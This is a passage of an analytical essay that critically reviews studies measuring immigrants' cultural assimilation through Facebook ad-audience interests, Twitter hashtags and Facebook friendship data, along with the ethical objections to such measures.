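Stewart and colleagues tested whether musical taste measures assimilation by scoring immigrants from nine countries on the top 100 US musical interests and comparing the results with Vigdor's cultural index. That index uses census data on adults' English, marital status, number of children and whether their spouse was born in the United States. A statistical model predicts from these facts who is an immigrant. A group scores 100 if the predictions are no better than a coin flip and 0 if they are always right.

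The Facebook scores fell into a high group of four countries (Canada, the Philippines, Mexico and India) and a low group of five. The authors write that the general trend mirrors Vigdor's, and cite Canada and the Philippines as scoring above the low group. They don't mention where Vigdor places Mexico or India.

| Country of birth | Vigdor's cultural index, 2009 | Facebook music score |
|---|---|---|
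| Canada | 100 | High |
| Philippines | 72 | High |
| South Korea | 64 | Low |
| Guatemala | 57 | Low |
| El Salvador | 56 | Low |
| Mexico | 53 | High |
| Vietnam | 53 | Low |
| China | 45 | Low |
| India | 38 | High |

India comes last on Vigdor's index, and Mexico ties with Vietnam for sixth. The high group averages 66 and the low group 55, but without Canada the high group's average falls to 54. The check therefore fails for Mexico, the country the study is about. Vigdor's composite index, which adds economic and civic measures, doesn't change this, because Mexico and Guatemala tie for last among the nine countries.

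The music score could still be right, since an immigrant from India could have an Indian spouse and listen to a lot of American rock. But if marriage and musical taste are that separate, Vigdor's index can't validate the music score. The regression suggests that the score may partly measure familiarity with English, which is widely used in Canada, India and the Philippines, but that wouldn't explain Mexico's high score.

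### Is the comparison circular?

The labels "African American" and "Hispanic" were ethnic affinities that Facebook inferred from what people liked, posted and engaged with. Facebook didn't ask users about their race (Matthew, Miller and Tucker, 2024, *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*). It described the categories as "based on affinity, not ethnicity" (quoted in Zang, *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*).

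The study therefore used people's Facebook activity both to sort them into ethnic groups and to compare the groups' tastes. If following rap artists helped put users in the African American category, that category would contain too many rap fans. How much weight Facebook gave to music, if any, is unknown.

Relying on Facebook's Hispanic label probably understates Mexican Americans' assimilation, because people with more assimilated tastes are less likely to be labeled. In a hypothetical group of 100 Mexican Americans, 50 follow a lot of Latin music and 50 follow only rock. If Facebook labels 40 of the Latin music fans but only 10 of the rock fans as Hispanic, Latin music fans will make up 80 percent of the labeled group.

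Matthew and colleagues found signs of this kind of error in ads they ran in August 2017. Ads aimed at each affinity group mostly reached the areas where census figures would predict, so the labels carried information about ethnicity. But ads aimed at African Americans reached more people, relative to the Black population, in former slave states. They conclude that Facebook's software was better at recognizing Black users there because their cultural interests differed more from those of other users.

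The problem may also distort the comparison between generations. All three later-generation groups included only users labeled Hispanic. It is unclear whether the first generation was restricted in the same way, because the paper calls this group Mexican immigrants in one place and "Hispanic Mexican ex-pats" in another. If immigrants needed only the expat label to be included in the main comparison, it left out the least Hispanic-seeming members of the later generations but not of the first.

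Identifying Anglos was a different problem, because Facebook had no category for white users. Matthew and colleagues approximated one by taking everyone outside the African American, Asian American and Hispanic categories. Stewart and colleagues don't explain how they identified Anglos. If they used the same method, their Anglo group would include every Mexican American Facebook had failed to label, which would make the two groups look more alike.

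Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook's inferences are a "black box" and the study's main limitation. They cite a comparison with voter records in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018) as evidence that the labels are generally quite reliable. Speicher, Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register, and checked how many of those on Facebook had the matching label. The label matched for 83.8 percent of white voters and 82.5 percent of Black voters, but only 50.8 percent of Hispanic voters. The evidence is therefore weakest for the Hispanic label, on which all three Mexican American groups depend. The circularity problem also depends on whether the Hispanic voters Facebook missed had different tastes from those it found, which the comparison couldn't show.

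When Zang ran a similar test in January 2020, the Hispanic category covered only 27.3 percent of Hispanic voters on Facebook. The African American category covered 43 percent of Black voters and 39 percent of white voters, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. That category had 87 million users by then, three times as many as in the music study, so Facebook had evidently changed it. The 2020 figures therefore can't be applied to the earlier data.

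Critics had attacked these categories because advertisers could use them to discriminate, and Facebook announced in August 2020 that it would retire them. As a result, nobody can now repeat the American study with its original groups. Advertisers could still choose interests such as "Hispanic American Culture," but Zang found in January 2021 that this option reached 5,800 Hispanic voters in North Carolina and 16,000 others.

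## Do later studies support the measure, and what are the ethical objections?

Later research supports some of the patterns in the German study, especially the higher scores of men and young people. But it has mostly used other measures, so it doesn't test the assimilation score itself.

### Two indexes instead of one

The 2018 score falls when migrants keep up interests from home, even if they follow just as many German topics. Kim, Sîrbu and colleagues (2022), in *Origin and destination attachment*, used Twitter hashtags to try to measure attachment to the home and destination countries separately. They inferred each user's nationality from where the user and their friends tweeted, and defined residence as the country where the user spent most of 2018. They counted a user as a migrant if the two countries differed.

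The team then assigned hashtags to countries by looking at which non-migrants used them. If most of a hashtag's users came from one country, it belonged to that country, and otherwise it was international. "Salvini," the name of an Italian politician, counted as Italian, while "Trump" counted as international. Each migrant received two scores:

Origin attachment = hashtags specific to the country of origin / all the migrant's hashtags

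Destination attachment = hashtags specific to the country of residence / all the migrant's hashtags

For example, an Italian in Korea who used 100 hashtags, five of them Italian and three Korean, would score 0.05 and 0.03. The team's preprint *Home and destination attachment* (2021) reported similar averages of 0.051 and 0.034. When the team shuffled the hashtags randomly among users, the averages fell only to 0.038 and 0.024, so most of the average score would arise even if migrants picked their topics at random.

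Scores differed clearly with the language migrants tweeted in. Those who wrote over 90 percent of their tweets in the language of their new country averaged 0.034 for origin and 0.041 for destination, while those who wrote under 10 percent in it averaged 0.072 and 0.019. But people who tweet in German will naturally use German hashtags, so the comparison may partly measure language twice. The Facebook studies have the same problem.

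The two indexes are also not fully independent, because they have the same denominator and can't add up to more than 1. A migrant who uses 10 German hashtags out of 100 scores 0.10 for destination attachment, and adding another 100 hashtags about Syria would halve that score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their indexes trade off against each other, unlike Berry's two dimensions, and argue that this is more realistic because people must divide their attention. They may be right about attention, but that doesn't solve the problem with the 2018 score.

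Most migrants scored low on both indexes. Berry would call this marginalization, but the team renamed it "globalisation" because many of these people may prefer international topics. By contrast, *Characterising different communities of Twitter users* (2021), which used the same indexes, found that non-migrants averaged 0.447 for attachment to their own country. Part of that gap comes from the method, which assigns any hashtag used by only one non-migrant to that person's country. The hashtag can then count as national attachment even if it is a private joke.

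The team compared its results with Vigdor's cultural index, as Stewart and colleagues had done. Among 292 immigrants in the United States, destination attachment rose with the index and origin attachment fell, as expected, but both correlations were only about 0.2 in size. When the researchers averaged the migrants' attachment scores by nationality, neither correlation was statistically significant.

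The sample was also small and unusual. The team started with people who had tweeted from Italy in 2015, followed their networks to almost 60 million users, and ended up with 3,226 migrants. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) describes the study as having "somewhat limited validity" for this reason, but calls the method widely applicable.

### Retention among immigrants from eight countries

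Weber returned to the subject with Facebook data in 2026. Khatua, Jurgens and Weber (2026), in *Digital Diasporas*, measured cultural retention among immigrants in the United States from Bangladesh, Brazil, France, Germany, India, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam. For each country they chose between 9 and 14 interests in areas such as food, music and sports. They then compared immigrants with people who still lived in the country of origin:

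Cultural retention = (interested immigrants / all immigrants from that country) / (interested people at home / all people at home)

All four numbers are counts of Facebook users. If 30 percent of German immigrants and 60 percent of people in Germany have the chosen German interests, retention is 0.5. The formula divides by the size of the group rather than by its total interests, so an immigrant who takes up baseball doesn't lower the score.

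This solves one problem but brings back the bias from heavy Facebook use, which the 2018 score corrected for. Immigrants who use Facebook more than people in their home country, perhaps to keep in touch with family, will collect more interests of every kind and appear to retain more of their culture.

The choice of interests also matters. One of the Brazilian interests, Texas de Brazil, is a steakhouse chain based in Texas. Brazilians in Dallas are more likely to come across it than Brazilians in São Paulo, so it could raise their retention score for reasons that have little to do with keeping their culture. The users Caravaca and colleagues surveyed found 44 percent of their own Facebook interests mostly irrelevant. Khatua and colleagues argue that Facebook's large advertising revenue "implicitly affirms the validity and reliability" of its interests, but an advertiser can profit from labels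 that are only somewhat better than chance.

The team divided each country's immigrants by age, sex, education and, as a sign of wealth, type of phone. This gave 288 possible groups, of which 214 had enough data. They dropped any count of 1,000 or less. This avoids the inflated counts for small audiences that may have affected the earlier studies, but it can also remove the groups with the lowest retention. For example, they would keep a group of 3,000 immigrants if 40 percent had the chosen interests but drop it if 25 percent did.

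Retention was high overall. In the simplest model, women aged 18 to 34 who used Android phones and hadn't disclosed their education scored 0.97, almost the same as people at home. Men scored 0.08 lower than women, and people with advanced degrees scored 0.09 lower than those who hadn't disclosed their education. The lower score for men fits the German study, in which men came closer to German interests, although the two studies share no migrant group.

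Differences between countries were much larger than those between men and women or between age groups, as the models' adjusted R² shows. Adjusted R² is the share of variation a model explains, with a penalty for each added predictor.

| Predictors of retention | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education and phone | 0.03 |
| The same, plus gap in GDP per person | 0.10 |
| The same, plus civil liberties | 0.25 |
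| The same, plus five cultural differences | 0.55 |
| The same, plus a separate term for each country | 0.54 |

The measures of cultural difference come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and "power distance," or how far people accept hierarchy. Khatua and colleagues conclude that immigrants retain more of their culture when their home country is culturally further from the United States. They say the rise from 0.03 to 0.55 "strongly confirms" this.

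It confirms much less than that, because the study covers only eight countries. Every group from Brazil has the same value for individualism, so each cultural predictor takes at most eight values across the 214 groups. Five random predictors with one value per country would on average explain about five-sevenths of the differences between the eight countries, giving an unadjusted R² of roughly 0.42, compared with the actual 0.57. The significance tests also treat the 214 groups as independent. Civil liberties, for example, has a p-value below 0.001 in the paper, but a rough calculation with eight countries as the sample gives about 0.07.

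The paper also seems to describe its calculation of cultural distance incorrectly. It defines the distance as the logarithm of the absolute gap between two countries' scores, and gives the gap in individualism between the United States and Brazil as 60 − 36. The logarithm of 24 is about 3.18, but the lowest value in the summary table is 4.394, the logarithm of 81. The values in the table fit a different formula, which subtracts the other country's score from the American one and adds 100 before taking the logarithm.

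Hofstede's power distance scores are 40 for the United States, 35 for Germany and 94 for the Philippines. The second formula turns these into 105 for Germany and 46 for the Philippines, whose logarithms match the highest and lowest values in the table. If the regression used these numbers, it treated Germany as the most distant country and the Philippines as the closest, when the reverse is true. The positive result for power distance would then mean that immigrants from more distant countries mostly retain less, with the other dimensions held constant.

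Retention rises with the gap in GDP per person between the United States and the country of origin, but is not significantly related to the country's own GDP per person. Since the American figure is the same for everyone, the two measures contain the same information. They give different results because taking the logarithm of the gap places Germany and France far from the six poorer countries, and those six close together. The finding therefore depends on lower retention among German and French immigrants, for which wealth is only one possible explanation.

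Immigrants also retained more when their group was larger in the United States, and less when they came from countries with more political freedom or more languages. These results are also limited to eight countries. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern for culture on Twitter, where larger differences in individualism went with less attachment to the country of origin. Both studies have problems, so there is little reason to prefer either finding.

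### Friendships between Syrians and Germans

A much larger study, *The Social Integration of International Migrants* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2026), used friendships instead of interests. It drew on Facebook's internal records on about 350,000 Syrian migrants and 18 million Germans. Two authors work at Meta, and the others had access through an agreement with the company.

The team identified Syrians by a hometown or high school in their profile, or by Facebook's earlier prediction of where they lived. The sample's age and county distributions closely matched official statistics, but women made up 32 percent of the sample, compared with 40 percent officially. The researchers measured social integration by how many German friends a migrant had nearby, whether the migrant wrote anything on Facebook in German, and how many local German groups the migrant had joined.

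Syrians had five local German friends on average, but half had at most one. About 30 percent produced content in German, and most had joined no local German groups. The team also surveyed 3,413 Syrian users. Those with more German friends on Facebook were more likely to have visited a German's home, or eaten out or played sports with Germans. Dubois and colleagues had no comparable check on whether their score reflected migrants' everyday lives.

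Men and younger adults had more German friends than women and older adults, even after the researchers accounted for differences in Facebook use. A separate German household survey shows the same pattern. These findings make it less likely that the sex and age gaps in the 2018 score came entirely from the choice of topics. They don't rule that out, because a woman can have few German friends and still share German women's tastes.

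The two studies give very different impressions of how far apart the groups are. Arabic-speaking migrants scored 0.643 for interests, nearly two-thirds of parity. Expressed as a similar ratio, Bailey and colleagues' friendship counts put Syrians at about 4 percent of parity (5 local German friends, compared with 123 for Germans). These results are compatible because following Berlin on Facebook takes no one else's agreement, while a friendship does. But reading 0.643 as the degree to which migrants have joined German society would be misleading. Bailey and colleagues explicitly distinguish social integration from assimilation, which they define in terms of cultural identity and do not study.

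Their data also shows change over time, which the advertising data could not. Syrians who arrived in 2015 or 2016 had an average of 1.4 German friends after three months in Germany, and three years later they had 7.3. The share of their content in German rose from 1.7 to 4.2 percent. But newcomers almost have to start with few German friends, so the growth in friendships doesn't show whether their tastes in music or food also changed.

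Syrian migrants averaged 7.9 local German friends in a county at the 90th percentile and 3.9 in one at the 10th. Integration tended to be highest in rural areas and was low in many midsize cities. To find out whether place itself caused these differences, the team followed 31,721 Syrians who moved between counties. Those who moved to a county where Syrians had more German friends began making German friends faster, and those who moved the other way slowed down. The researchers estimate that nearly three-quarters of the regional variation is due to place.

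That result complicates any score given to a migrant group, since the same person would integrate at a different speed in another town, partly because of the Germans who live there. Khatua, Zagheni and Weber (2023) had already reversed the usual question in *Host-Centric Social Connectedness of Migrants in Europe on Facebook*, asking which members of the host population are more likely to form ties with migrants.

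Bailey and colleagues found that 94 percent of Germans in their sample had no local Syrian friends on Facebook. Younger people and men had more such friends than older people and women did, although older people and women were more likely to join groups that supported immigration. The researchers suggest that the difference in friendships is partly because Syrian migrants are more often young and male, and people tend to befriend others like themselves. When Germans moved, their tendency to befriend Syrians rather than other Germans became almost the same as their new neighbors', so it depended mainly on where they lived rather than on a fixed attitude.

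### The survey of Mexican immigrants

The most direct test of the American study would be to ask Mexican immigrants about their tastes and compare the answers with Facebook's data. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Evaluating Immigrants' Cultural Assimilation by Using Digital Trace Data* describes the researchers' plan for an online survey that would recruit respondents through Facebook ads and check the validity of Facebook's data. Respondents would also refer family members, so the team could compare generations within a family instead of relying on the three stand-ins.

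The description of the 2019 study's code also mentions "a traditional survey" alongside the advertising data, but no results appear to have been published. The institute's project page lists none, and the 2022 survey by Grow and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project, was about COVID-19 and did not test interests.

### Anonymous counts and harm to groups

The researchers' main ethical defense is that they use only anonymous, aggregate data and don't try to change anyone's behavior. *Digital Diasporas* adds that the data carries no risk of identifying individual users. This is a good defense for ordinary use of the audience estimates, since Facebook rounds the counts, hides small ones and gives researchers no names.

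It doesn't cover harm to a group, as several of the same researchers concede in *Using Facebook and LinkedIn Data to Study International Mobility*. Without identifying anyone, a politician could cite the score of 0.503 for Arabic-speaking women as proof that they refuse to fit in. The score's weaknesses make this worse. The gap between women and men may come partly from the choice of topics, and Facebook's unannounced changes to its definitions, which the chapter also acknowledges, could make a group appear to be becoming less like the majority.

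In the chapter, the researchers also concede a problem with consent, because Facebook infers users' interests without asking them. The researchers can't ask users either, because they see only anonymous counts. A survey would solve this but reach far fewer people.

Other ways of getting better data are more intrusive. Kim and colleagues had to infer the nationality of individual Twitter users. They obtained ethics approval, stored the data securely and published only national totals. They note that privacy is especially important when studying minorities such as migrants. Bailey and colleagues could check their measures far more thoroughly than Dubois and colleagues could, but only because Meta holds detailed records of people's friendships, locations and posts.

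*Digital Diasporas* gives these issues little space. In the paper's checklist, the authors marked questions about negative social effects, possible misuse and consent as "NA." Yet its maps show how strongly each immigrant group engages with its own culture in different states, and someone hostile to immigrants could use them too.

### Should the majority be the standard?

Another objection, which would remain even with perfect data and everyone's consent, is that the assimilation score measures migrants by how far they fall short of the destination group. Dubois and colleagues call parity "full assimilation," and it is hard to use that term without implying that migrants ought to reach it. The later chapter's neutral definition of assimilation, as only a distance between groups, helps with this. But nobody scores Germans on how closely they match their Syrian neighbors, although a neutral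 distance would be the same in both directions.

Khatua and colleagues, who include Weber himself, cite the American study by Stewart and colleagues among research that took the host country's perspective and assumed that successful integration depends mainly on immigrants' efforts. This criticism is fair when applied to the score, which includes nothing about how locals treat immigrants. It is less fair to the paper as a whole, since the theory of segmented assimilation explains immigrants' paths partly by the poor neighborhoods where they settle.

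*Digital Anchors, Diasporic Spaces*, a study of 852 posts in Facebook groups for Polish migrants in Scotland, argues that Berry's four outcomes are too rigid to describe how people adapt online, because adaptation can vary from one part of life to another. A migrant might cook Polish food, follow Scottish politics and listen to American rap. This criticism of Berry applies at least as much to a measure that takes a single median across hundreds of interests.

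Researchers also disagree about whether more assimilation is better for migrants. Kim and colleagues warn that too much of it can harm migrants' well-being, make the host country less diverse and cause both countries to lose international connections. Khatua and colleagues, however, cite a finding by Angelini, Casi and Corazzini that immigrants who identified strongly with the host country were more satisfied with their lives. This is a correlation, and people may also come to identify with a country because their lives there are going well.

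Measuring how migrants are doing can still be justified, because the results can lead to help rather than blame. Bailey and colleagues estimate that, where more integration courses were available, a 10 percent increase in completed courses per Syrian raised the number of friendships with Germans by 18 percent. They compared places that had more unemployed teachers qualified to run the courses when the Syrians began to arrive with places that had fewer. A government can act on that finding by hiring teachers, without trying to change migrants' taste in music.
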